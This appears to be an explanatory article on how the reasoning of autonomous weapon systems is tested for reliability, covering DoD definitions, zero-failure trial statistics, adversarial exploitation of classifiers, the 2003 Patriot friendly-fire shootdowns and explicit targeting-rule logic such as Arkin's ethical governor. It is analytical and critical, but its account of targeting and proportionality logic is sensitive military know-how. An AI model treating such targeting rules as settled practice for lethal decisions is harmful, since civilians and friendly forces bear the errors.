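# How the reasoning of autonomous weapon systems can be analysed and tested for reliability

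## What a test of a weapon's reasoning has to show

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person has activated it, can select and attack a target without any further human decision. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article also describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes). Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets after losing all radio contact with its operators.

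"Reasoning" here means the chain of computations between an autonomous weapon's sensors and its warhead, and does not imply that the machine thinks. Whoever decides whether to field the weapon needs to know how often that chain goes wrong, in which situations and why, and has to learn most of this from tests before any fighting starts.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The usual starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can watch it and stop the attack, and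 the Department calls this kind operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot.

The definition has hardly changed since 2012. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Department dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 text, but also defined an operator as a person. A larger revision may follow, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive. The 2023 wording applies until a new directive replaces it.

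The two categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Department accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group that an operator can select, but not a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets. Testers also need different evidence in this case, because the drones have to tell a tank of that formation from every other vehicle in the area, whereas to attack an intact formation they have to find a group of vehicles at roughly the expected place.

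A change in policy can also let a weapon attack without an operator's approval, with no change to its hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. A good record under that arrangement would be little evidence of how the same drone would perform without an operator's decision.

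Other governments and scholars define the term differently. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the proposals into two families. Under what they call the standard view, shared by the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many others, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets. They find this too broad, since it includes landmines (which the Pentagon excludes from its directive by a separate clause) and perhaps even a chatbot that chooses people online and sends them propaganda. The other family requires more. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no such weapons. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that the weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own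 internal states, and possibly the rules by which it changes them. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites its own rules could almost certainly never pass the tests the law requires, so this definition would settle the legal dispute in advance. A United Nations expert group agreed on wording for *lethal* autonomous weapon systems that stays close to the American text. The American definition is useful for testing because it names the act for which somebody must produce evidence, a machine's selection of a target.

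Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as platforms that process data to assist the people who decide, and dates their use to the 1970s. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a current example, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social-media posts, and notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. Because a person has to act on the system's information or recommendation, a test has to cover the software together with its user. If the software proposes a wrong target once in 100 proposals and the officer on duty catches half of these errors, about one strike in 200 goes wrong. If the officer has come to approve every proposal, one in 100 goes wrong with the same software. Wood and colleagues list this tendency to defer to a machine, known as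 automation bias, among the common objections to decision-support systems. With an autonomous weapon, nobody is there to catch the error at that point, so the software's own failure rate becomes the failure rate of the attack.

### One engagement, from sensor to attack

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for an hour with orders to destroy mobile missile launchers. After 40 minutes, its infrared camera picks up a long vehicle beside a barn.

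The first stage is perception, which identifies what is there. The image software finds an object with eight wheels and a tube along its back, labels it "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91, and computes its position. It also labels two small warm shapes nearby as people.

The reasoning software then works out what follows from these findings. The munition stores a description of itself and its surroundings, called a world model. This contains a map of the permitted area, a list of where friendly units are, the time left in the mission and the remaining battery charge. The software checks the new object against this model. The vehicle is inside the permitted area, no friendly unit is listed within two kilometres, and the mission has 20 minutes left. The software infers that the vehicle is an enemy launcher and a permitted target.

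In the last stage, selection, the software scores the available actions: attack now, keep circling, ask the operator for confirmation or abandon the target. "Attack now" scores highest, partly because the battery is low.

Any one of the three stages can cause a wrong attack while the other two work as designed. The image software may mistake a mobile crane for a launcher, which is an error of perception. It may correctly identify a launcher that belongs to the munition's own side, but the munition wrongly treats it as an enemy's because it moved into the valley after the friendly list was last updated. Or the munition may correctly identify an enemy launcher but attack as a school bus comes down the road, because the scoring formula gives too much weight to destroying the battery and too little to sparing the bus. An observer would see the same thing in all three cases, a munition diving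 on a vehicle it should have left alone. Each error needs a different repair. For example, training the image software on more pictures of cranes would not correct an outdated friendly list.

### Reliability and its conditions

Reliability is the probability that a system behaves correctly under stated conditions. Both halves of that definition need work before anyone can measure it.

To judge whether a weapon's decisions are correct, testers need one figure for how often it attacks the wrong object and another for how often it fails to attack a proper target. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A munition that always returned without attacking would cause no unintended engagements, but it would have no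 military use. The two figures come from different trials, because flights over a range that holds only enemy launchers cannot show how often the weapon would attack a bus.

The conditions are harder. For a mechanical fuse they are things like temperature, vibration and age, and an engineer can reproduce them in a chamber. The munition's behaviour depends on every vehicle that might be in the valley, on light, weather and camouflage, on what else is on the road, and on what the enemy has found out about the weapon. Engineers describe such a mixture by an operational profile, a statement of how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. If situations of kind *i* make up a share *wᵢ* of all engagements, and the weapon fails in a fraction *fᵢ* of them, its overall probability of failure is

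*p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …*

The fractions *f* belong to the weapon. The shares *w* belong to the war, and a test range cannot supply them.

For software that learns from examples, the conditions also matter in the training data. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study that American scientists and engineers wrote for the Air Force, describes two qualities such data should have. Soundness means that each example is a legitimate input, and completeness means that the examples cover everything the system could receive. The committee considered completeness much harder to achieve, because nobody can collect data on scenarios that have not yet occurred, except in a simulation. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Snow or a new model of truck can cause one. Another chapter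 of the study, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), calls it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose testers do have a profile they trust, run the weapon in situations drawn from it, and see no failures. How much have they learned about the weapon's reliability?

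Let *p* be the probability that the weapon fails in a single trial. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that fails once in 100 engagements on average has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10 trials without a failure and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100. Ten clean trials are thus almost no evidence against a failure rate of that size. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, testers need so many clean trials that a weapon with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all no more than 5 times in 100:

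(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − *p*) is negative, so that the inequality turns round on division, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 trials, 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, and one in a million requires about 3 million. The number of trials is approximately 3 divided by the limit, *p*. At one live flight a day, 2,995 trials would take more than eight years, so most of the trials for any demanding claim have to be simulated. Testers then have to account for the differences between the simulator and the real valley.

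The 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the office had reason to believe before the test. For a limit of 1 in 100, the test takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is.

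The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays unchanged, that the trials come from the operational profile, and that the test oracle (the rule or judge that determines whether a behaviour in a test was right) is correct. A failure of any of these assumptions can be undetectable from the number of clean trials.

Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent trials. Suppose testers build 13 scenarios in a simulator and run each one 23 times, for a total of 299 runs. If the simulator and the weapon's software are deterministic, every repeat must give the same result as the first run, so the testers have only 13 trials. If the weapon passes all 13, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 21 per cent. Adding small random variations to each run helps only to the extent that they could change the outcome.

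Ordinary engineering violates the assumption that the system stays unchanged. If the munition fails on trial 200, a programmer repairs the fault, and the next 99 trials are clean, the repaired version has been tested only 99 times, and the repair may have introduced new faults. The problem is permanent with machine learning because the usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on the new situations, and the National Academies point out that retraining produces a new version that needs to be evaluated again. The trial count therefore restarts with each update. Software that keeps learning while in use has no fixed version to count trials for, which the committee called "particularly vexing for testing".

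If the judges miss some failures, the upper limit that the trials support for the failure rate rises in proportion. For example, if they notice only half of the failures, at random, then 299 trials without a noticed failure support a limit of 1 in 50, and it takes 598 to support 1 in 100. Judging whether the munition hit a launcher is easy, since the testers put the launcher there themselves. It is much harder to judge whether an attack was acceptable with two people standing by the vehicle, and two qualified lawyers may disagree. The worst case is a blind spot that the judges share with the weapon's designers, because no number of trials will reveal it.

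### An enemy who chooses the situation

The assumed operational profile is directly unreliable in war because an opponent sets some of the shares *w* on purpose. In most engineering, these shares come from nature or users' habits and change slowly.

Suppose the munition works perfectly except when a certain kind of netting covers a civilian truck, in which case it attacks the truck 9 times out of 10, and that such netting appears in one situation out of 10,000 in the profile. The overall failure probability is then 0.00009, well below 1 in 1,000. A campaign of 2,995 trials drawn from this profile has a 76 per cent chance of showing no failure at all, and the resulting claim, at most 1 failure in 1,000, would be true. If the enemy then finds out about the netting and hangs it on every truck in the valley, the weapon will fail in 90 per cent of its engagements with trucks. The software is the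 same and the testers' arithmetic was correct, but the overall failure probability has risen because a situation that was rare in the profile now makes up nearly all the situations the weapon meets.

Running more trials from the same profile does not solve this problem, because the test bounds only an average over situations, and a well-informed enemy can push the failure rate towards the largest single *fᵢ*. To bound the largest *fᵢ*, testers have to divide the situations into kinds and test each kind separately. With ten kinds and a limit of 1 in 100 for each, they need 2,990 trials, and one of the ten kinds must be situations with the netting.

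The largest *fᵢ* is an upper bound, and the actual value will usually be lower, because an enemy seldom knows a new weapon's weak spot on the first day, and decoys and netting take money and time. But the enemy can learn, since an army fires the same model of munition hundreds of times, the other side examines the results, and its units copy whatever has worked. In its testing rules, the U.S. Department of Defense likewise asks for weapons that function against "adaptive adversaries".

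### The size of the state space

The number of different situations a weapon could meet quickly becomes unmanageable. Its state space is the set of all possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions. Even if the munition's situation varied in only ten conditions (type of vehicle, camouflage, viewing angle, distance, light, weather, terrain, people nearby, radio jamming and the age of the friendly list), with ten values each, there would be 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. At one simulated engagement per second, running each combination once would take about 317 years, and adding an eleventh condition with ten values would increase that to about 3,170 years.

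This count covers only single snapshots. The munition builds its world model over time, so its action can depend on what the camera recorded a minute ago as well as what it records now. Two successive snapshots allow ten billion times ten billion combinations.

This growth does not affect the zero-failure test. The test needs 299 trials whether the state space holds a thousand combinations or ten billion, just as an opinion poll needs no larger a sample in a large country than in a small one. But testers must draw the combinations at random from the right profile. The size of the space starts to matter when they no longer trust the profile and want to know whether a bad combination exists anywhere in the space, which an enemy will also be trying to find out.

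Testing every combination of ten conditions with ten values each would take ten billion tests. Many software faults need only two conditions to coincide, and about 120 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different conditions. But those tests can cover at most 12 per cent of the 120,000 combinations of three values, so a munition that errs only at dusk, against netting, with an old list of friendly forces may well pass. The alternative is to have a computer search a simulation for failures, much as an enemy would.

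### Testing from the outside and from the inside

The discussion so far has treated the weapon as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. In a black-box test, testers arrange a scene, release the munition and record what it does. This requires no access to the manufacturer's code, works the same way for hand-written rules and neural networks, and measures the weapon's behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about. But the test also records a success when the weapon does the right thing for the wrong reason.

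The munition might request an update to its friendly list by radio before each attack, and a programming error might make it treat a missing reply as "no friendly units here". If the request times out in one flight out of ten, friendly launchers are near the target in one flight out of 1,000, and the two are unrelated, the error can cause an attack on the munition's own side in one flight out of 10,000. Testers who watch only the outcome would need about 30,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing such an attack even once.

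Instrumentation is the recording of a system's internal states so that testers can see how it reached a decision. If the munition logs each request, reply and conclusion, the log will show the timeout next to the words "no friendly units", whether or not a friendly launcher was nearby. Testers then need only 29 flights for a 95 per cent chance of catching the error at least once. Observing an accident would usually take far more flights, because a faulty step is usually far more common than the accident it can lead to. The recordings also show at which stage an engagement went wrong, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has based a diagnostic method on this.

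How much testers can learn from a log depends on the kind of software that produced it. The friendly-list check is a rule that a person wrote, so testers can read its recorded steps directly. The image software that gave the launcher a score of 0.91 is more likely to be a deep neural network, whose internal states are very long lists of unlabelled numbers. The National Academies note that models of this type are still hard to interpret and compare them to black boxes. Testers can easily record the numbers but will have trouble telling which of them was wrong. Instrumentation also multiplies the work of the oracle, since someone has to decide what a correct intermediate conclusion would have been at every stage the log covers.

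Recording should ideally continue after the weapon enters service, because that is when the distribution shifts will appear. The National Academies want both the fielded model and its input data streams instrumented, so that developers can recover the exact observations behind a change in behaviour. They add that commercial tools for this often rely on a constant, fast data connection, which is not available in most Air Force operations, especially in a crisis. A loitering munition also destroys its recorder on impact, so any data it has not transmitted by then is lost.

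Test organisations use such evidence for verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, and for validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. If the specification never mentioned friendly launchers, the munition could still pass verification, and only validation would reveal the omission. Test organisations also use the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects test evidence to a claim about the fielded system.

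For the munition, such a case might claim that in daylight, over open country, fewer than one attack in 1,000 will strike something the commander did not intend. Its evidence would be 2,995 trials without such a strike. The argument would have to support each assumption behind that number separately, with a record of how the testers sampled the situations, proof that the software version never changed, and a check of the judges against cases with known answers. The trials offer no support for the claim when an enemy chooses the situation. The people who write the case must either limit the claim to opponents who do not adapt, which few commanders would accept, or add other evidence, such as trials in which an independent team studies the weapon and then chooses the situations.

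## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and the U.S. Army has operated it since the early 1980s. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch a map of the sky on screens. A computer tracks the objects that the radar detects, classifies them and can run the launch sequence, though the soldiers can override it. In the Pentagon's terms, the Patriot is semi-autonomous when the crew decides on each launch and operator-supervised when the computer does.

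During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen on board. The American inquiries remain largely classified, but the published summaries give enough detail to trace the Tornado error from the radar to the launch.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions, coming directly towards them. Their equipment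 sent the object an identification request and received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

The radar had detected a real object, so the decisive error arose in the computer's reasoning about what the object was. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its programmed criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

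Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of the Patriot, found the mistake hard to understand. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he said that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, whereas the Tornado was subsonic. In one minute a HARM covers at least 120,000 feet and a Tornado roughly 50,000. The inquiry did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much the computer's classification depended on speed.

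In identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio request with a code that marks the aircraft as friendly. The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check of its encrypted mode, Mode 4, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, which the cockpit did not necessarily warn the crew about. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes at the Patriot battery. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder. The computer's rule had the same weakness as the hypothetical munition's rule, which takes a missing radio reply to mean that no friendly units are nearby.

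The crew had little other information. The inquiry described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning apart from its headquarters rather than under computer control. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic that would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

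The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds for the same decision. Neither source explains its figure. The discrepancy affects how much the crew can be blamed, because they might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute but could barely have read the screen in 10 seconds.

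The Patriot itself did not have to malfunction to shoot down the Tornado. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) uses the case to distinguish reliability from safety, because parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident together. The computer applied the criteria it had, and the crew obeyed their rules of engagement, the orders that state when soldiers may fire, so both could have passed a check against the written specification. McCarthy singles out the misclassification and the battery's dependence on one means of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

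### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot, had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. He was flying back to his aircraft carrier when two Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala.

U.S. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*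 adds that soldiers violated the procedures for bringing the battery to launch status, which the Post does not mention.

Three matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If each report wrongly identified an aircraft as a missile once in 100 cases, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together once in a million. If one fault in shared software or shared data caused every error, all three could be wrong together once in 100. The soldiers had no way of knowing whether the errors were independent or had a shared cause.

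Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with the battalion involved, gives more detail in *Blue On Blue*, much of it from unnamed sources. In his account, the screens of Echo Battery, which fired, showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and heading for the battery itself. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers into operation, which started an automated launch sequence. A tab on the screen would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check. If this is accurate, the soldiers' last decision was to make the battery ready, and the system then launched the missiles automatically.

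Riggs's team had also seen false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Some came from friendly aircraft, while others matched nothing in the sky. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army document, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working on the night White died. Postol inferred from the British summary that the battery that hit the Tornado had no working recorder either. He doubted that anyone could confirm that its crew had properly interrogated the aircraft. Without recordings, investigators had to rely heavily on frightened soldiers' memories of what their screens had shown.

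### What the inquiries blamed

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that the Tornado's failed transponder led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot's crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement without negligence. The failed transponder cannot explain all of the Patriot's errors, however, because Riggs's team saw missile tracks where nothing was flying.

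The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from attacking a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile. This was one of eight contributory factors, which the inquiry did not rank. The others were the classification criteria, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's own IFF, airspace routing and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

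The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's overall performance in the war. Its summary names three shortfalls: Mode 4 performed very poorly, the various air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, and the Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic operation were poorly suited to the war. The Army had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to consider each target. The Board wanted changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control. The summary does not list the rules of engagement as a shortfall.

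Hawley traces the crews' over-reliance on the computer to decisions made years earlier. The designers automated one function after another without working out what was left for the soldiers to do, or whether they could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but never checked whether they could. Developers did not fully correct the errors, and operator training did not cover them. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, units learned to trust it without question. They practised rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

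Hawley and the Board both wanted people to make the firing decisions, but Hawley put more weight on expertise, because an operator who has learned only to agree with the computer gains little from an extra button. A later operational test of revised software partly supports his concern, since friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. However, the crews were poorly trained before the test, and by Hawley's own reasoning such a test cannot separate the software's weaknesses from the operators'.

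The same kind of mistake happened at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, using a different air-defence system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group noticed a supposed anti-ship missile was showing as a friendly track shortly before a voice on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting.

### Two losses, three denominators

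The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, so friendly aircraft could have been sighted millions of times. It concluded that with so many possible sightings, even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown. Hawley instead counted the 11 targets that American Patriot units attacked. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a rate he called unacceptable.

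| What one counts | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by U.S. Patriot units | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Every flight paired with every fire unit (illustrative upper bound) | 2,460,000 | 2 | 1 in 1.23 million |

The last row gives only an upper bound on the number of pairings, because no aircraft flew within range of all 60 units. The other two rates are also uncertain because there were so few losses. If the losses were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 52 per cent of engagements and from about 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 flights.

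A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, but a commander who has just heard that a battery has fired wants to know the share of engagements that are mistakes, which here was 18 per cent. That share depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on the weapon. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up 0.2 per cent of engagements, and if Iraq had fired none, they would have made up 100 per cent.

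Because enemy missiles were scarce, a silent transponder was also poor evidence of hostility. If the transponder had failed on one flight in 100, a figure invented for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights in the war, compared with nine ballistic missiles. Before anyone considered its flight path, a silent object would have been about 46 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as one of those missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted a critic who argued that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane.

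At these rates, a test record with no shootdowns might also have revealed little. If the rate was one loss in 20,500 flights, 3,000 test flights would have had an 86 per cent chance of producing no shootdown. If it was one in 1.23 million encounters, 3,000 encounters would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of producing none. By the zero-failure formula, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown to rule out the first rate with 95 per cent confidence, about 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war.

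The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, so test flights with working transponders would not have exposed the fault, however many were flown. Testers would have had to fly an aircraft down towards the battery with its transponder switched off. If the computer misclassified half of such approaches, five flights would have given a 97 per cent chance of at least one misclassification. However, the Army's own tests had already shown misclassifications, and many training exercises had shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, so a shortage of trials does not explain why the Army went to war with the problem unresolved.

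### Reliability in use

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that no single score can describe a weapon's reliability. He is responding to critics who say that autonomous weapons distinguish soldiers from civilians too unreliably to be lawful. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, but less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Wood adds that a reliable system must at least be predictable, and that its predictability depends on who is making the prediction. A dog's owner, for example, can foresee behaviour that a stranger cannot. Testers should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user.

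Wood also distinguishes malfunction from predictable misbehaviour. An anti-radiation missile that homes in on the strongest radio source will attack a civilian transmitter if someone fires it where civilian transmitters are operating. In his view, the missile has behaved reliably, and whoever used it there is at fault.

Riggs's account offers some support for this. On the night that White died, officers of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18 turn into an enemy missile on their screen. They had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and the aircraft survived. The next day Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders held back because they no longer trusted the system. The battery's software was presumably unchanged, but this loss of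 trust had made it less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Competence only partly explains Alpha's restraint, since the battery was further to the rear and had more time. Its officers also saved the aircraft by not carrying out an order to launch. An assurance case could hardly rely on soldiers doing that again, and the same distrust might get people killed if the next track were a real missile.

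The Tornado shootdown fits Wood's account less well. The computer had the same broad criteria wherever the Army put it, and testers could have measured how often it misclassified a silent, descending aircraft without knowing who would operate it. The crew needed that figure to predict what their weapon would do. Anyone who had read the test reports could have foreseen the failure, but the crew, whom the British inquiry considered fully trained, had no such warning. If reliability depends on the user, it also depends on whether testers tell the user what they found.

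If an autonomous weapon has no supervising operator, its only users are the people who set its criteria, load its identification codes and decide where to send it. They have to foresee, before they activate the weapon, that a friendly aircraft might not answer its identification signal.

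## Targeting rules written as explicit logic

The people who deploy an autonomous weapon can foresee its behaviour more easily if its rules are readable. Several research groups have therefore written parts of the laws of war, and the orders for a particular mission, as logical statements that software checks before each attack. Explicit rules also allow mathematical proofs that cover every decision a program can make, which trials cannot do.

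### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an early example of targeting rules written as explicit logic, with funding from the U.S. Army Research Office. His ethical governor is a component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the point of release, or block the attack and report the reason. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed.

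The governor works from a list of constraints, each of which is either a prohibition or an obligation. A constraint has a description in plain English, a note of its legal origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form that the software can evaluate. The ban on attacking cultural property has the form

*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

which is true when the weapon has identified a target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory and need special two-key permission to change. The rules of engagement for a single mission go into a short-term memory.

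In one demonstration, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. A hospital stands to the west of the convoy, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone's controller proposes an attack. The governor first turns the sensor data and mission data into statements such as "target is in the kill zone". It then checks that all the prohibitions are false, which they are in this case. Finally, it checks that at least one obligation is true, so the drone holds its fire unless a rule requires an attack, even when no rule forbids one. Here the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies.

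The last step is proportionality, in which the governor searches for the combination of weapon and release point that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians. Arkin's team had given the convoy a military necessity of 2 on a scale of 5, which permits low collateral damage but not medium. The governor rejects release points from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the flats. It selects one that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi, and permits the attack. In a second demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The conditions of the rule on cultural property are met, so the governor blocks the attack.

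In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) declared the design, implementation and testing complete. The two demonstrations tested whether the logic gives the intended answer when its evidence is correct, and the team described accurate target identification as a major assumption. The team had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop, and the figures for weapon effects were hypothetical. Even if the two scenarios had been drawn at random from a trusted operational profile, two trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 78 per cent. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the governor. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that after handing in such a project "you just finish", with little or no feedback.

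The design also has a weakness that the demonstrations did not address. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence that triggers it is present. If the drone's map omits the cemetery, the system never generates the statement about a cultural landmark, the prohibition presumably counts as false, and the attack goes ahead. The Patriot's computer similarly treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A safer rule would require positive evidence, such as a recent survey that found no landmark in the area, but it would also block many lawful attacks.

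### Proportionality as a formula

The governor's limits on collateral damage came from a table that its designers had made up for the demonstration. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, tried to write the legal tests themselves as formulas. They give every possible attack two numbers, the military advantage it should bring (*MA*) and the incidental harm it should do to civilians (*IH*). An attack passes the proportionality test if

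*IH / MA ≤ p*

where *p* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. A second test, harm minimisation, picks the attack with the lowest ratio. A third comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker has to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The system uses explicit rules to run the legal tests and a learned part, possibly a deep neural network, to supply the two numbers for advantage and harm. To train the learned part, people would rate many possible outcomes of attacks for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and a statistical model would learn to predict their ratings. Kwik and colleagues argue that the legal tests have to be transparent, but that a less transparent method is acceptable for estimating advantage and harm because commanders already judge these qualitatively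 and subjectively.

This split makes the easiest part of the decision the most transparent. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and the learned part rates an attack at 10 for advantage and 4 for harm. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.4, which is below *p*, so the attack counts as lawful. If different raters had taught the model to put the advantage at 7, the ratio would be 0.57 and the same attack would count as unlawful. An investigator could check the arithmetic in the log but would have trouble tracing the source of the 10. The law also doesn't specify a value for *p*, so somebody has to choose one.

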